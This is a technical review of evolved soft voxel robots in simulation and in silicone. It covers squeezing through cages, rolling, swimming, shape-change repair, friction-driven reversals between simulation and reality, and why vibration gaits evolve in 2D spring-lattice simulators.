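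One version of the task measured fitness by how far the robot's farthest voxel reached, and the other by how many voxels were outside the cage after 20 muscle cycles. The algorithm also rewarded size, because a small robot could walk out without squeezing. For the analysis, the researchers kept only robots with a slice that spanned the full 11 voxels in both directions. They acknowledged that this criterion only approximates the need to squeeze.

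By default, VoxCAD checks only surface voxels for collisions, which might have let a robot slip through the wall of the cage. To prevent this, Cheney and colleagues made the program check every voxel at every time step, although this could make a simulation up to six times slower.

In the reaching task, the best robots extended an average of 15.7 voxels beyond the cage, often by unfolding an arm through a hole. In the escape task, the best robot of each run got an average of 140 of its voxels outside, and the record was 611 out of 1,130. One robot curled its sides inward and got out completely, but it needed more than the allotted 20 cycles. Robots made of a material ten times softer averaged 174 voxels outside, even though they were larger.

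Cheney and colleagues were puzzled that most of the winners were made of a single material, unlike the robots that had evolved on flat ground. They suggested that a body with only one type of muscle can shrink all at once to enter the hole. When it swells again, it only bulges around the edge. Two opposed muscles in a reaching arm would also work against each other, since one would shorten as the other lengthened.

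They also raised a possible timing error. The simulation was supposed to stop when every muscle was back at its resting size, but because time advances in steps, it probably stopped slightly before or after that. A robot made of one muscle might then have gained reach by being slightly swollen. But with 1,000 steps per muscle cycle, stopping one step late would change a voxel's length by less than 0.1%.

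### From walking to rolling

Soft bodies can also change their resting shape while they move. In a 2017 experiment, Kriegman and colleagues evolved robots of 4 × 4 × 3 voxels for 10,000 generations. Each voxel had a resting length and an offset in its muscle timing, and both changed steadily from a starting value to a final one over the robot's ten-second life. A robot could begin as a walking quadruped and end as a rolling lump. In a comparison group, each robot's resting shape and timing stayed fixed throughout its life.

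Rolling robots covered five to six body lengths per second, while robots that trotted or galloped covered less than one. Rolling evolved in 25 of the 30 runs with changing bodies, compared with 6 of the 30 runs with fixed bodies. The changes helped evolution find the gait, but the robots did not need them to roll. When the researchers froze the finished robots in their starting form, the median speed fell only slightly.

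Rolling is hard to evolve gradually, because a walker that falls over early cannot walk for the rest of the test. A robot that falls at the end has already covered its distance and gains about another body length by toppling forward. Kriegman and colleagues observed lineages that evolved this final "dive". Later mutations moved the fall earlier and earlier in life, until the robots rolled from the start.

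The dive exploits a small gap in the fitness function, much as tall block creatures did by falling over, but it led to a gait that works for the whole test. The rules here allowed rolling, unlike those of the other 2017 study by Kriegman and colleagues.

The rolling bodies that evolved with lifelong change also kept most of their speed after 1,000 successive random changes to their muscle timing, while the walkers tended to stop moving after the first. A gait that needs so little precision is less likely to rely on feet landing at a favorable point in a time step. Kriegman and colleagues suggested that this robustness might also help a design work in reality, but they did not build the robots to test this.

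### Land, water and weight

In *Evolving soft locomotion in aquatic and terrestrial environments*, Corucci, Cheney and colleagues (2017) studied how material stiffness affects the way robots move. They tested five stiffnesses, from 0.001 to 10 megapascals, with 15 runs of 5,000 generations for each stiffness on land and in water. The frequency and timing of the muscles also evolved. The algorithm rewarded distance, a low proportion of muscle and few voxels.

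On land, the softest robots collapsed under their own weight and moved any distance only by sprawling as they settled. The next softest crawled and inched along. At 0.1 megapascals the robots bounced and ran, and at 1 and 10 megapascals they stood up and walked on legs. Distance increased with stiffness up to 1 megapascal and then leveled off.

The softer land robots tended to vibrate or bounce at higher frequencies than the walkers. Each robot had a fixed number of muscle cycles, so one that doubled its frequency gained no extra strokes and had half as much time to travel. Vibration also appears in two-dimensional spring lattices.

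In water the trend reversed, and softer robots swam faster. Many had tentacles or wings of passive tissue that flapped when muscles elsewhere in the body moved. Some of the best swimmers at the highest stiffness produced thrust by vibrating rapidly as parts of their bodies struck each other.

The water model offers a possible explanation. It has no gravity, and the only force from the fluid is a drag on each piece of the robot's surface:

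F = ½ · ρ · C · A · v²,

where ρ is the density of the fluid, C a drag coefficient of 1.5, A the area of the piece and v its speed at right angles to its surface. A flap that sweeps a distance L at speed v feels a force proportional to v² for a time L/v, so its total push is proportional to v·L. A fast stroke one way and a slow return along the same path therefore leave a net push. A collision could create this difference in speed by knocking a flap back abruptly.

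That would be a sound way to swim in this simplified fluid if the simulator calculated the collisions correctly. But the engine's developers had warned against drawing scientific conclusions from collisions between soft bodies, so these swimmers need a rerun with a shorter time step at least as much as the Jitter does.

Other swimming strategies depend on what the model leaves out. Some of the fastest robots had a hollow body like a jellyfish's bell, but open at both ends to reduce drag. Real animals can gain thrust by squeezing water out of such a cavity, but Corucci and colleagues pointed out that their model does not include this force. It also omits vortices. A shorter time step would not correct either omission, so the open tube may work well in the simulated fluid but poorly in water. Corucci and colleagues therefore limited their conclusions about swimming to the simulation.

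The researchers also moved whole populations from land to water, or from water to land, halfway through 9,000 generations. Robots that had started on land became worse swimmers than those that had evolved in water throughout. Robots that had started in water seemed to become better walkers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some lineages shortened their tentacles into legs, and others kept them for balance.

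*Convergent evolution in silico reveals shape and dynamic principles of directed locomotion*, a preprint reviewed by the journal *eLife*, used simulated evolution to study which body features help any creature move along the ground. Robots of up to 4 × 4 × 4 voxels evolved under Earth's gravity, Mars's gravity, or about 1% of Earth's gravity, which represented the reduced weight of a body in water. This "water" had a floor and no drag, whereas Corucci and colleagues' water had drag and no floor, so the two sets of swimming results are not comparable. Fitness was average speed over 30 seconds. In shorter tests, robots that started fast and then fell over or curved away often beat robots with a steady, straight gait.

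In all three environments, the fastest robots had fairly symmetrical bodies and an intermediate number of modules (groups of neighboring voxels that move in step). This also held for larger grids and for a direct encoding, so a CPPN's tendency to produce regular shapes cannot fully explain it. The fastest robots' muscle timing was never completely symmetrical along both horizontal axes, as expected, since a body whose shape and timing are identical front to back has no preferred direction of travel.

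The researchers called bilateral symmetry a "law-like pattern" for efficient locomotion. A reviewer objected that they had measured only speed, which is a poor measure of efficiency or the strain on limbs. The researchers narrowed some of their wording but added no other measure, and the reviewer still objected. The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that symmetry helps simulated voxel robots travel fast over flat ground.

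### Steering without a controller

The muscles in these experiments repeated a fixed cycle regardless of their surroundings, except for changes in timing during a robot's life. In *No-brainer*, Mertan and Cheney (2024) evolved robots that respond to their surroundings through their materials alone. They used Evolution Gym and two signals, each either on or off. Each of four types of sensory voxel widened or narrowed in response to one of the signals. Two types of muscle followed a fixed sine wave in opposite phase, and no neural network connected the voxels.

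The goal was to evolve robots for every possible pattern of behavior. Two signals have four combinations, and a robot can move left or right under each, which gives 16 patterns. The algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive of the best robot found for each combination of behavior and body features, so a slow robot that reverses direction does not have to compete with a fast one that always goes right.

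Mertan and Cheney tested every robot once in a long run with changing signals and four times in short runs with fixed signals. They discarded any robot that moved in different directions under the same signals in the two kinds of test. This removed gaits that depended heavily on their starting position, but it would not reveal an error present in every test.

Evolution found robots for all 16 patterns of moving left or right in response to two on/off signals. One robot moved right when exactly one signal was on and left otherwise. Its sensory voxels changed its shape, and the same muscle rhythm then moved it the other way. Robots that ignored both signals traveled farthest, followed by those that responded to one and then those that responded to both. The hardest pattern required telling a single signal from none or two.

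Mertan and Cheney then linked five of the robots by hand so that one robot's direction of movement set a signal for another. Together the robots worked as a one-bit memory circuit. The researchers assumed that one robot's movement could switch another's signal, but did not model how. The robots show that a change of shape can reverse a gait, but they depend on idealized voxels that detect a signal and change width in response, with no sensor, wiring or power supply.

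### Muscles with no power supply

These gaits can be read as evidence of what soft materials make possible. Squeezing through a hole requires a body that deforms, and passive tentacles work because they bend. There is also some physical precedent in a hand-designed silicone robot, cited in the 2015 paper, that squeezed under a barrier with 2 centimeters of clearance. However, a person operated that robot through air tubes, while every muscle voxel in the simulations has its own invisible power source.

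The simulated muscles can be very strong. In the cage experiment, the edges of the muscle voxels lengthened and shortened by 14%, so a voxel that cannot expand pushes on its surroundings with a pressure of roughly 14% of its elastic modulus. This is 1.4 megapascals for the stiffer robots, about 14 times atmospheric pressure. For the softer robots it is about a tenth of that, which is much easier to imagine in an inflatable machine. Neither kind had to carry a pump or battery to produce this pressure.

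The penalties for muscle did not remove this advantage. The 2013 penalty and the energy measure that Corucci and colleagues used both counted muscle voxels rather than measuring the work the muscles did. A robot that vibrated rapidly therefore received no larger penalty than one that walked slowly with the same share of muscle.

These limits affect some results more than others. The finding that a deformable body can pass through a hole smaller than itself does not depend on exact muscle strength, but a jumper's speed, or its advantage over a walker, could easily change with a realistic power supply. The robots in these studies were only simulated, but Song and colleagues cite pneumatic polymer chambers among the manufacturing advances narrowing the gap between simulated and physical soft robots.

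## Silicone robots that pulsed in place or moved backwards

Changing the air pressure around a soft robot can power it without a pump in its body. Hiller and Lipson (2012) did this in *Automatic Design and Manufacture of Soft Robots* with a robot that an evolutionary algorithm had designed to travel forward.

They built it from closed-cell silicone foam, which traps air in sealed bubbles, and open-cell silicone foam, which lets air flow in and out. When the pressure in the chamber fell, the trapped air expanded and the closed-cell foam swelled, while the open-cell foam stayed roughly the same size. Raising the pressure reversed the change. Cheney and colleagues, who reprinted images of the robot in 2013, give the change in volume as 20%. Lowering the pressure by a sixth would produce that much swelling if the foam offered no resistance, but silicone resists stretching, so the real drop must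 have been larger.

The design took about two days of computing on one quad-core machine. A laser cutter then cut out each layer of foam, and silicone sealant held the layers together. The materials cost less than a dollar.

The built robot's performance matched the simulation to within 15%. Hiller and Lipson also evolved beams that bent into chosen shapes, and the physical beams came within 0.5 to 7.6% of the predictions. The robot was very slow. *Design and Manufacturing of Tendon-Driven Soft Foam Robots* (Kastor, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) puts its speed at 0.4% of a body length per second, so it needed more than four minutes to travel its own length. The hand-designed foam robot in that paper, which used motors to pull cords, was about ten times faster.

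The experiment showed that people could build an evolved arrangement of soft materials and that it moved about as well as predicted, but not that such a robot could work outside the chamber. The chamber also limited which designs anyone could test, because all the closed-cell foam was under the same pressure and so swelled at the same time. Most of the gaits that Cheney and colleagues found in 2013 needed two muscles working in opposition, which a single chamber cannot provide. With only one robot built, the 15% figure is weak evidence of how well the simulator would predict other robots.

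### Recovering from damage by changing shape

Kriegman, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Automated shapeshifting for function recovery in damaged robots*, moved the air supply inside the body. Their robot was a quadruped of 140 voxels, with a 6 × 6 × 3 torso and four 2 × 2 × 2 legs. The physical version used hollow silicone cubes that swelled when pumped with air.

The experiment began in Voxelyze, the physics engine behind VoxCAD. Every simulated voxel grew and shrank by half its volume five times per second, and a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) set each voxel's timing. Evolution produced 20 timing patterns, which moved the robot between 6.2 and 7.7 body lengths in four seconds.

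The researchers then cut pieces off the simulated robot in nine ways, from half a leg to three quarters of the body. For each kind of damage, they compared two repairs. One kept the damaged shape and evolved new muscle timing. The other kept the old timing and evolved a new resting size for each remaining voxel, with edges between 0.25 and 2 centimeters long. Changing the shape often restored more of the lost distance than changing the timing, and it never did significantly worse.

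Robots that had lost all four legs usually evolved new ones by swelling parts of the torso, although the fitness function did not explicitly reward having legs. The repaired robots were faster than the intact ones. To check whether they were faster just because they were bigger, Kriegman and colleagues evolved muscle timing for an intact quadruped enlarged to eight times its original volume. It was no faster than the normal-sized one. However, its muscles still changed length by the same number of millimeters, so its strokes were smaller relative to its body.

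Losing half the body led to stranger solutions. Some robots fell onto their sides and crawled in that position. Others stayed upright by swelling the stump into a wide hind leg. One of the best enlarged its two remaining legs as far as the rules allowed, shrank its spine and flipped onto its back. It then walked lengthwise, with its legs swaying at the front and back. The flip probably added a little distance, like the final dive of the robots that evolved to roll, but the robot still had to walk for the rest of the test.

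This robot existed only in simulation. For the physical tests, the researchers chose the shapes that had evolved after the loss of three or four legs, because large groups of neighboring voxels in these bodies needed similar amounts of air.

### Why the silicone quadruped could not walk

The physical robot only partly reproduced the new shapes. Kriegman and colleagues connected the 36 voxels of the top layer and eight voxels at the corners to a single air inlet, and punctured the other voxels to let them collapse. The top layer swelled as intended, but the outer voxels inflated more than the inner ones, which limited how much pressure the robot could take. A version with thicker walls did not reach the full target shape, while one with thinner walls inflated even less evenly but came closer to the intended curve of the body.

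Kriegman, Mohammadi Nasab and colleagues (2019) report in *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs* that the silicone robot could not move from place to place before or after damage and only pulsed on the spot.

Weight was one reason the quadruped had trouble walking. Each hollow voxel was 3 centimeters wide and weighed 4.3 grams, so the full robot weighed about 600 grams, and its thin walls could not fully support it. The researchers placed it on a small glass dish, which let its body change shape but hindered walking by lifting its legs off the table.

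Thicker walls would not have been a simple remedy. Kriegman and colleagues treated each voxel as an inflated sphere, for which the pressure needed to stretch the wall is approximately

p = 2·E·ε·t / r,

where E is the elastic modulus of the silicone, ε the fraction by which the wall stretches, t its thickness and r the radius. Doubling the thickness doubles the pressure a voxel can push with at a given stretch, but it also doubles the weight.

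Friction caused trouble even when the robot was only changing shape. To form the body that had evolved after the loss of three legs, the robot had to drag its remaining leg inward and tuck it underneath, but the silicone leg often stuck to the surface.

The air supply also made walking unlikely. Different parts of the simulated body swelled at different moments, but the physical robot's active voxels all shared one inlet and swelled together. They were also spread symmetrically around the body, so the robot had no preferred direction of travel.

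The physical robot never had the separate muscle timings that made the simulated one walk, so its failure does not show how the simulated gaits would perform on a real floor. The tests did show that silicone could partly take the evolved shapes.

### Simulating every possible small robot

The follow-up study started with much smaller bodies. Kriegman and colleagues considered every robot that fits in a 2 × 2 × 2 grid, where each position is empty or holds a passive or active voxel. They simulated all 6,561 (3⁸) possible designs in under two hours on a 16-core processor, without using mutation or successive generations.

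Many of the 6,561 designs were rotated copies of one another. A body turned by 90 degrees counts as a separate design, but it should travel just as far in a different direction.

All active voxels followed the same rhythm of four cycles per second. They swelled by up to 90% of their resting volume and returned to normal size, but never shrank below it, because real silicone cubes buckle in complicated ways when air is sucked out of them. After a brief settling period, each design had 15 cycles in which to move. Its fitness was

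F = √[(x_end − x_start)² + (y_end − y_start)²],

which is the straight-line distance between the first and last positions of its center of mass, in whatever direction it went.

Only a lopsided body could travel, because every muscle swelled in unison. A cube of eight active voxels and a cube of eight passive voxels both scored zero.

Kriegman and colleagues also made the physical voxels half as wide as the quadruped's, at 1.5 centimeters, and kept the walls 1 millimeter thick, which reduced each voxel's weight to 1.2 grams. By the formula above, a voxel half as wide needs twice the pressure for the same stretch, so it should also sag less under a load. Holes between neighboring active voxels replaced much of the tubing. The researchers found leaks by inflating the robots under water and looking for bubbles. Tools and materials for fifty robots cost $622.

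Kriegman and colleagues built 108 designs, including the 100 with the highest simulated scores. The most built in any similar earlier project they surveyed was 16. But they connected only nine of the 108 to an air supply and measured how those moved, in three trials each. The other 99 show that the designs could be manufactured, and they compare these to an architect's sketches.

### The right distance in the wrong direction

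For these trials, the researchers dusted the floor with cornstarch to reduce friction. They inflated each robot 90 times at 6 kilopascals, about 6% of atmospheric pressure, and compared its path with its simulated path over 23 cycles.

Seven of the nine robots were full cubes with different mixtures of active and passive voxels. The other two had a flat torso of 2 × 2 voxels with a single voxel attached as a limb. The limb was active in one, and the torso in the other. These two traveled farthest of the nine both in simulation and in reality.

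If the two rankings were unrelated, the same pair would top both about once in 36 times. The agreement is probably not due to chance, but it may not mean much. The two winners were nearly the same shape and the other seven were all cubes, so the result could reflect a single correct prediction, that a body with a limb travels farther than a cube.

The winners also moved in the opposite direction from their simulated versions. In simulation, the robot with the active limb pushed itself away from the limb, but the silicone robot used the limb to pull itself along. The robot with the active torso likewise pushed off its torso in simulation and pulled itself with its torso in reality.

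The fitness formula ignores direction because squaring removes the sign. A simulated robot that moves 3 centimeters to the right and a silicone copy that crawls 3 centimeters to the left both score 3, even though their positions differ by 6 centimeters.

The total distances also look more alike than they should, because the silicone robots ran for almost four times as many cycles as the simulated ones. A silicone robot that matched its simulation in centimeters therefore covered only about a quarter as much ground per cycle. Its voxels were also 1.5 times as wide as the simulated ones, so in body lengths it covered only about a sixth as much per cycle.

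Kriegman concludes in the doctoral dissertation *Design for an Increasingly Protean Machine* (2020), which reprints the study, that there are several reality gaps rather than one. In these experiments, the gap was fairly small for net displacement but much wider for velocity, which includes direction.

For some purposes a reversal would be harmless, because the owner of a robot that always goes backwards can turn it around. But someone trying to improve the design would misunderstand how it moves. Lengthening the limb to strengthen its push, for example, might make the real robot worse at pulling.

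### What Coulomb friction leaves out

Kriegman and colleagues suspected the simulator's Coulomb friction model, in which a contact can resist a sideways force of up to μN (a constant μ times the pressing force N), whatever its area. That works well for many hard, dry objects, but soft silicone can also cling to a surface, and a larger contact clings more strongly. A better formula for such a contact is

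F_max = μN + τA,

where A is the contact area and τ is the interfacial shear strength, the sideways force that each unit of area can resist because the surfaces stick or interlock.

The extra term can determine which end of a robot slides. Suppose a 6-gram robot has one swollen part and one flat part. The swollen part is almost round, so it touches the floor over a small area, but it has lifted the body slightly and carries 60% of the weight. The flat part carries the other 40% over an area equal to the undersides of two voxels. As the swollen part shrinks, it pulls the two ends together, and the end with the weaker grip slides. The table uses the simulator's static friction coefficient of 1, but the weight distribution, contact areas and shear strength are illustrative.

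| | Swollen part | Flat part |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the weight | 60% | 40% |
| Contact area | 0.2 cm² | 4.5 cm² |
| Grip from weight, μN | 35.3 mN | 23.5 mN |
| Grip from area, τA, with τ = 50 Pa | 1.0 mN | 22.5 mN |
| Total grip | 36.3 mN | 46.0 mN |

With Coulomb friction alone, the swollen part stays in place and the flat part slides toward it, but including the area term swaps their roles. In this example, a shear strength of about 27 pascals, roughly the pressure under 3 millimeters of water, is enough to cause the swap, because the robot is so light that even slight stickiness can matter as much as its weight. The robot's travel over a full cycle also depends on which end slides while the muscle is swelling, but changing which part stays in place during one half of the cycle can be enough to reverse the overall direction.

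Kriegman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Majidi and colleagues saw this kind of reversal in an undulating soft robot. The robot anchored itself on its expanded section and pulled the flat section along on surfaces with low shear strength, but anchored itself on the flat section and pulled the expanded one when shear strength was high.

This precedent shows that friction can reverse a soft robot's direction, but it does not fit the two silicone robots neatly. A simulator with only Coulomb friction has zero shear strength, so by the same rule its robots should have pulled themselves toward their active parts. Instead, the simulated robots moved away from their active parts, while the silicone robots moved toward theirs, as the rule predicts for a slippery floor. The rule may not apply directly because the bodies in the two studies were different. Still, the missing area term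 does not obviously explain why the simulation erred in the direction it did.

The direction of crawling can also affect how much friction matters. *Analysis of locomotion in a soft inchworm robot* describes a robot that crawls forward and backward. Its forward motion stayed within 6.4 millimeters of the model's predictions on several surfaces. When it crawled backward, friction dominated its motion and it made less progress.

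### Two attempts to correct the simulation

Kriegman and colleagues first tried to fix the problem by changing the simulator's settings, including the coefficients of static and sliding friction. They searched a grid of values for a combination that would make all nine simulated robots move in the same directions as their silicone copies, but found none.

The cause might have been a coarse model of the robot's underside. The simulation represented each silicone cube as a single voxel, so it could not show in detail how a bulging surface meets the floor. The researchers therefore replaced every voxel with a 3 × 3 × 3 group of smaller ones. To make each group swell into a rough sphere, they lengthened the connections between its central voxel and those in the middle of each face. They then repeated the search over friction values and again found no combination that worked for all nine robots.

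From these failures they inferred that Coulomb friction may not be accurate enough for this kind of movement. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on ruling out other explanations. They did not test it directly by running the simulation with an area-dependent friction law, and they did not report measuring the shear strength between the silicone and the dusted floor. A finer grid or a better model of how the cubes inflate and deflate might also have changed the result. The real robots also trailed an air tube, which could have tugged on such light bodies.

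The requirement that all nine match was also strict. One of them was the cube made entirely of active voxels. Its simulated version is perfectly symmetrical and stays in place at any friction setting, so if the silicone copy drifted at all, no setting could have reproduced its direction.

Adding adhesion to the simulation would require more care with weight. In a model with only gravity, elastic forces and Coulomb friction, a robot that is 100 times heavier and 100 times stiffer moves exactly the same way, because all the forces grow together. The simulated voxels had an elastic modulus of 10 megapascals, 100 times that of a very soft silicone. The study does not report their density, but its time step of 0.453 milliseconds would satisfy the engine's published rule only if they were about 800 times as dense as water. A one-centimeter cube would then weigh 0.8 kilograms. Adhesion does not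 depend on weight, so a realistic value of τ would have almost no effect on a robot this heavy. The researchers would have to scale up τ as well, or give the voxels realistic weights and use a much shorter time step.

### Model error without an exploit

The small robots that vibrated across VoxCAD's floor scored as they did because of an error in the simulation. The robots that moved backwards still beat the other seven under real friction. Because of the friction error, the simulation got their direction wrong and gave a misleading speed, but there is no sign that the error put them at the top of the ranking.

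Picking the best of 6,561 scores is a form of selection even without evolution, and the top designs can include some that owe their rank to an error. Evolution can also modify such a design so that it benefits more from the error with each generation. An exhaustive search can find only designs already on its list, which here contained bodies of at most eight voxels with one shared rhythm, leaving little room for refinement.

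Simulating the backwards-moving robots again with a shorter time step would probably not have revealed the problem. Kriegman and colleagues describe the simulated motion as quasistatic, meaning the bodies moved slowly enough that momentum mattered little. The robots are therefore unlikely to have travelled by bouncing on the floor.

The researchers planned to add random noise to the simulated surroundings and muscles, but this would not add the adhesion that the simulation lacked. If the score had counted only travel in a chosen direction, both winners would have received negative scores in the first physical trial, revealing the reversal.

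## Vibration as a recurring gait in two-dimensional spring lattices

Many robots evolved in two-dimensional simulators travel by shaking rapidly against the ground. The benefit of shaking depends on how quickly the simulator lets a muscle change length, so the muscle model matters at least as much as the floor model, which was the doubtful part of the simulation in most of the earlier cases. Researchers often work in two dimensions because flat bodies take less computing and leave fewer possible designs to search.

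### Sudden and gradual muscles

Medvet, Bartoli and colleagues (2020), in *2D-VSR-Sim*, presented a simulator in which each voxel is a square with a small rigid block at every corner. Damped springs join the blocks, and ropes limit how far apart they can move. The controller gives each voxel a number f between −1 and 1, and the program immediately resets the rest length of the voxel's springs so that the side becomes

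l′ = l·√(1 − 0.2·f).

The default voxel is 3 meters wide, so the rest length of its side can jump between about 2.7 and 3.3 meters. Only the rest length changes instantly, as Medvet, Nadizar and Pigozzi (2022) explain in *On the Impact of Body Material Properties on Neuroevolution for Embodied Agents*. The actual length takes longer to change because the voxel's corner blocks have mass, and its pace depends on the spring's stiffness and damping.

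Medvet and colleagues designed *2D-VSR-Sim* to make robots easy to optimize and say they did not aim to simulate a real robot. They acknowledge that two-dimensional designs have no clear physical counterparts. The software's code page now directs users to a newer program, 2D-MR-Sim.

Muscles in Evolution Gym change more gradually. The controller issues a new target 50 times per simulated second, between 0.6 and 1.6 times the resting length. The simulator then sets the spring's rest length to

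α · target + (1 − α) · current length,

where α is much smaller than 0.5. Bhatia and colleagues chose this rule to favor long, smooth movements over short, abrupt ones, because they thought a real actuator would behave more like that. Evolution Gym is still in common use. *Generative Evolutionary Design of Voxel-Based Soft Robots with Provable Optimality* (2026) uses it for its speed and convenience, and follows the usual practice of limiting robots to a grid of 5 × 5 voxels.

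### How often vibration evolved

The best count of vibrating robots comes from *Biodiversity in Evolved Voxel-based Soft Robots* (Medvet, Bartoli and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used 2D-VSR-Sim to evolve the bodies and controllers of robots with up to 5 × 5 voxels. Fitness was the distance traveled over flat ground in 30 seconds. The experiments produced about 30 million robots, and the researchers hand-labeled 5,200 simulations of robots taken from throughout the evolutionary runs.

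They defined galloping as a gait in which the whole body repeatedly leaves the ground, and crawling as one in which the robot always stays in contact with it. Vibrators move much like crawlers, but so fast that a viewer can hardly tell which parts are touching the ground. Idle robots make no useful progress.

| Behavior | Blob-shaped | Legged | Other shapes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 732 | 465 | 747 | 1,944 |
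| Galloping | 331 | 252 | 476 | 1,049 |
| Crawling | 170 | 469 | 576 | 1,215 |
| Vibrating | 534 | 210 | 248 | 992 |
| Vibrators as a share of robots that moved | 52% | 23% | 19% | 30% |

Blobs had fairly regular outlines. Without legs to swing, they had fewer ways to move, like the single-muscle VoxCAD bodies that bounced or jittered.

The hand-labeled robots included unsuccessful ones, so the table shows how often vibration appeared rather than how well it worked. Medvet and colleagues trained a program on these examples to classify the rest, and it identified behavior correctly about 78% of the time. In the final populations, legged crawlers were the fastest group and vibrating blobs came second. Crawling was the most effective behavior overall.

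Medvet and colleagues expected vibrating robots to be slower if built. They suggested that vibration evolved so often because the fitness function did not penalize wasted energy and the controller's design probably favored fast rhythms.

Each voxel had its own small neural network, which received messages its neighbors sent at the previous update. Suppose two neighboring networks each send the opposite of the last message they received. If both start with +1, both send −1 next, then +1, and so on. A fast rhythm therefore needs only one negative connection and no clock. A slower rhythm needs a delay, such as a longer chain of messages or feedback from the moving body.

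The researchers also noted that their result agreed with an earlier one on different robots. In 2016, Michał Joachimczak, Reiji Suzuki and Takaya Arita reported that vibration often evolved as an effective way to move in soft-bodied robots that transform from one shape into another. Frequent vibration is therefore not limited to 2D-VSR-Sim or to controllers that pass messages between voxels.

### How switching a muscle adds energy

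A simple calculation with a single spring illustrates why a muscle that acts suddenly can make vibration advantageous. It does not model a particular robot.

A spring of stiffness k that has settled at its rest length stores no energy. If the program suddenly makes the rest length longer by δ, the spring is now compressed by δ although nothing has moved. It stores

E = ½kδ².

The spring pushes its ends apart, and damping gradually absorbs the energy. If the spring settles before the next command, every switch adds the same amount of energy, so doubling the switching rate doubles the power supplied.

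When commands come faster than the spring can settle, the timing matters too. Suppose the rest length alternates between two values δ apart, and let u be the distance between the spring's actual length and the midpoint of those values, measured toward the rest length it is leaving. The switch then adds

E = kδu.

For a settled spring, u is δ/2, which gives the first formula again. A spring that has overshot its rest length has a larger u and gains more, while one that has barely begun to move gains less.

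The table applies this to a spring with 2D-VSR-Sim's default natural frequency of 8 oscillations per second and default damping ratio of 0.3. The values come from the exact equation for a damped spring whose motion has become regular.

| Switches per second | Energy added per switch, relative to ½kδ² | Relative power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 15 | 2.2 | 33 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 6 |

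Power peaks at about 15 switches per second. Two switches make one full cycle, so this is about 7.5 cycles per second, close to the spring's natural frequency, and each switch comes just as the spring has overshot. At 30 switches per second, the spring has too little time to move, and most of the benefit disappears.

By default, the controller in 2D-VSR-Sim can issue 30 commands per second, so changing direction at every second command gives almost the ideal rhythm for this spring. A whole robot has many springs and several natural frequencies, so its best rhythm may differ. Damping also absorbs part of the power, and only some of the rest moves the robot forward. Still, selection for distance could easily favor a controller that shakes the body at a rhythm the body responds to strongly.

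This energy comes from work done by the simulated muscle, not from the kind of integration error that drove the vibrating robots in VoxCAD. A smaller time step would therefore not remove the effect.

To favor energy-saving robots, researchers can use the simulator's built-in measure, which averages the squares of the control values. This measure does not include the energy used in switching, so a muscle held at f = 1 scores the same as one that flips between −1 and 1 many times per second. Penalizing high scores therefore favors smaller control values but not slower changes in them.

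The 2022 experiments on material properties partly support the energy argument. Medvet and colleagues evolved controllers for three fixed bodies (a biped, a comb and a worm) while varying one property at a time. Robots were faster when their muscles could change area more and when their springs were stiffer, with a correlation of about 0.3 in each case. Increasing the area change from 10% to 30% roughly triples δ, so a settled spring gains about nine times as much energy per switch. Raising a spring's natural frequency from 3 to 10 Hz makes the spring about 11 times as stiff and increases the energy by the same factor. The researchers also attributed the faster gaits to the greater energy available to the body.

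Damping, however, had almost no effect on speed, which counts against resonance as the main explanation for these robots. In the single-spring example, raising the damping ratio from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the energy gained per switch at the best rhythm from about 6.4 to 2.2 times ½kδ². A robot that depended on this resonance should slow down with more damping unless its controller found another way to move. Many evolved bipeds hopped or jumped, and their speed may have depended more on the strength of each push than on an exact rhythm.

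### Limits on how fast commands can change

Most researchers who use these platforms limit how often the controller can change its mind, but for different reasons.

| Platform or study | Interval between new commands | Fastest full cycle | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medvet and colleagues, default settings | 1/30 second | 15 per second | Avoid numerical instability |
| Bhatia and colleagues, default settings | 1/50 second, with gradual muscles | 25 per second, with small strokes | Gradual muscles favor smooth movements, more like a real actuator's |
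| *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* | Every fifth step, or 1/10 second | 5 per second | Limit fast dynamics that might become unstable |
| Meek and colleagues | Every twelfth step, or about 1/4 second | 2 per second | Give muscles time to reach their targets |

The last row refers to *Walk the Robot*, in which Meek, Tallent and colleagues (2025) tuned a controller for a hand-designed two-legged robot in Evolution Gym. They found that a muscle needed about 12 steps to move between full contraction and full expansion. If commands changed much faster, the opposing movements canceled out and the robot made no progress.

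The gradual rule weakens the muscle as well as slowing it. If the simulator updates the rest length continually and α is 0.1, the muscle pulls toward its target as if its spring had a tenth of the real stiffness. A full change of length δ then supplies 0.1 · ½kδ² of energy, a tenth of what an instant change would supply.

It also shrinks the stroke at high frequencies. Suppose a muscle closes the same fraction of the remaining gap at every step and covers 95% of it in 12 steps. If commands reverse every 12 steps, the muscle moves through about 90% of its range. If they reverse every 5 steps, it covers 55%, and if they reverse at every step, only 12%. Reversing at every step rather than every 12 gives 12 times as many strokes, but the muscle travels only about 64% farther per second. Fast switching still has some advantage, but much less than with a muscle that changes length instantly.

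An evolved robot may end up vibrating as fast as the researchers' limit allows. The fixed controller in *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* switched every muscle between full expansion and full contraction at each permitted command, the fastest rhythm possible under its limit. Mertan and Cheney evolved only the body to suit this controller. In all four combinations of terrain and grid size, these robots outperformed robots whose bodies and neural networks evolved together.

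The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of improving a body and its controller at the same time, since changing one can ruin its fit with the other. The experiment shows that a robot can travel well in Evolution Gym without sensing or a slower gait. It does not show that the fastest rhythm was the best, because the researchers tested only one fixed rhythm.

Three-dimensional studies often fix the actuation frequency, as Kriegman and colleagues did for their small silicone designs. When Corucci and colleagues let the frequency evolve in VoxCAD, the softer land robots also tended to vibrate or bounce. Vibration may therefore be common in two-dimensional studies more because the robots can evolve a high frequency than because they lack a third dimension.

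Most of the stated limits keep the simulation stable or help the controller, and none comes from measurements of a physical muscle. Even Evolution Gym's rule that actuators change gradually imitates real actuators only in a general way, so a gait that respects these limits may still need more power than a real robot could provide.

Integration error might add energy to some of the vibrating robots in 2D-VSR-Sim as well. With its default time step of 1/60 second, the simulator calculates about 7.5 steps for each oscillation of an 8 Hz spring, while VoxCAD's published rule requires about 40. The two programs use different solvers, so the VoxCAD limit does not apply directly, but rerunning the simulations with smaller steps would be a useful check.

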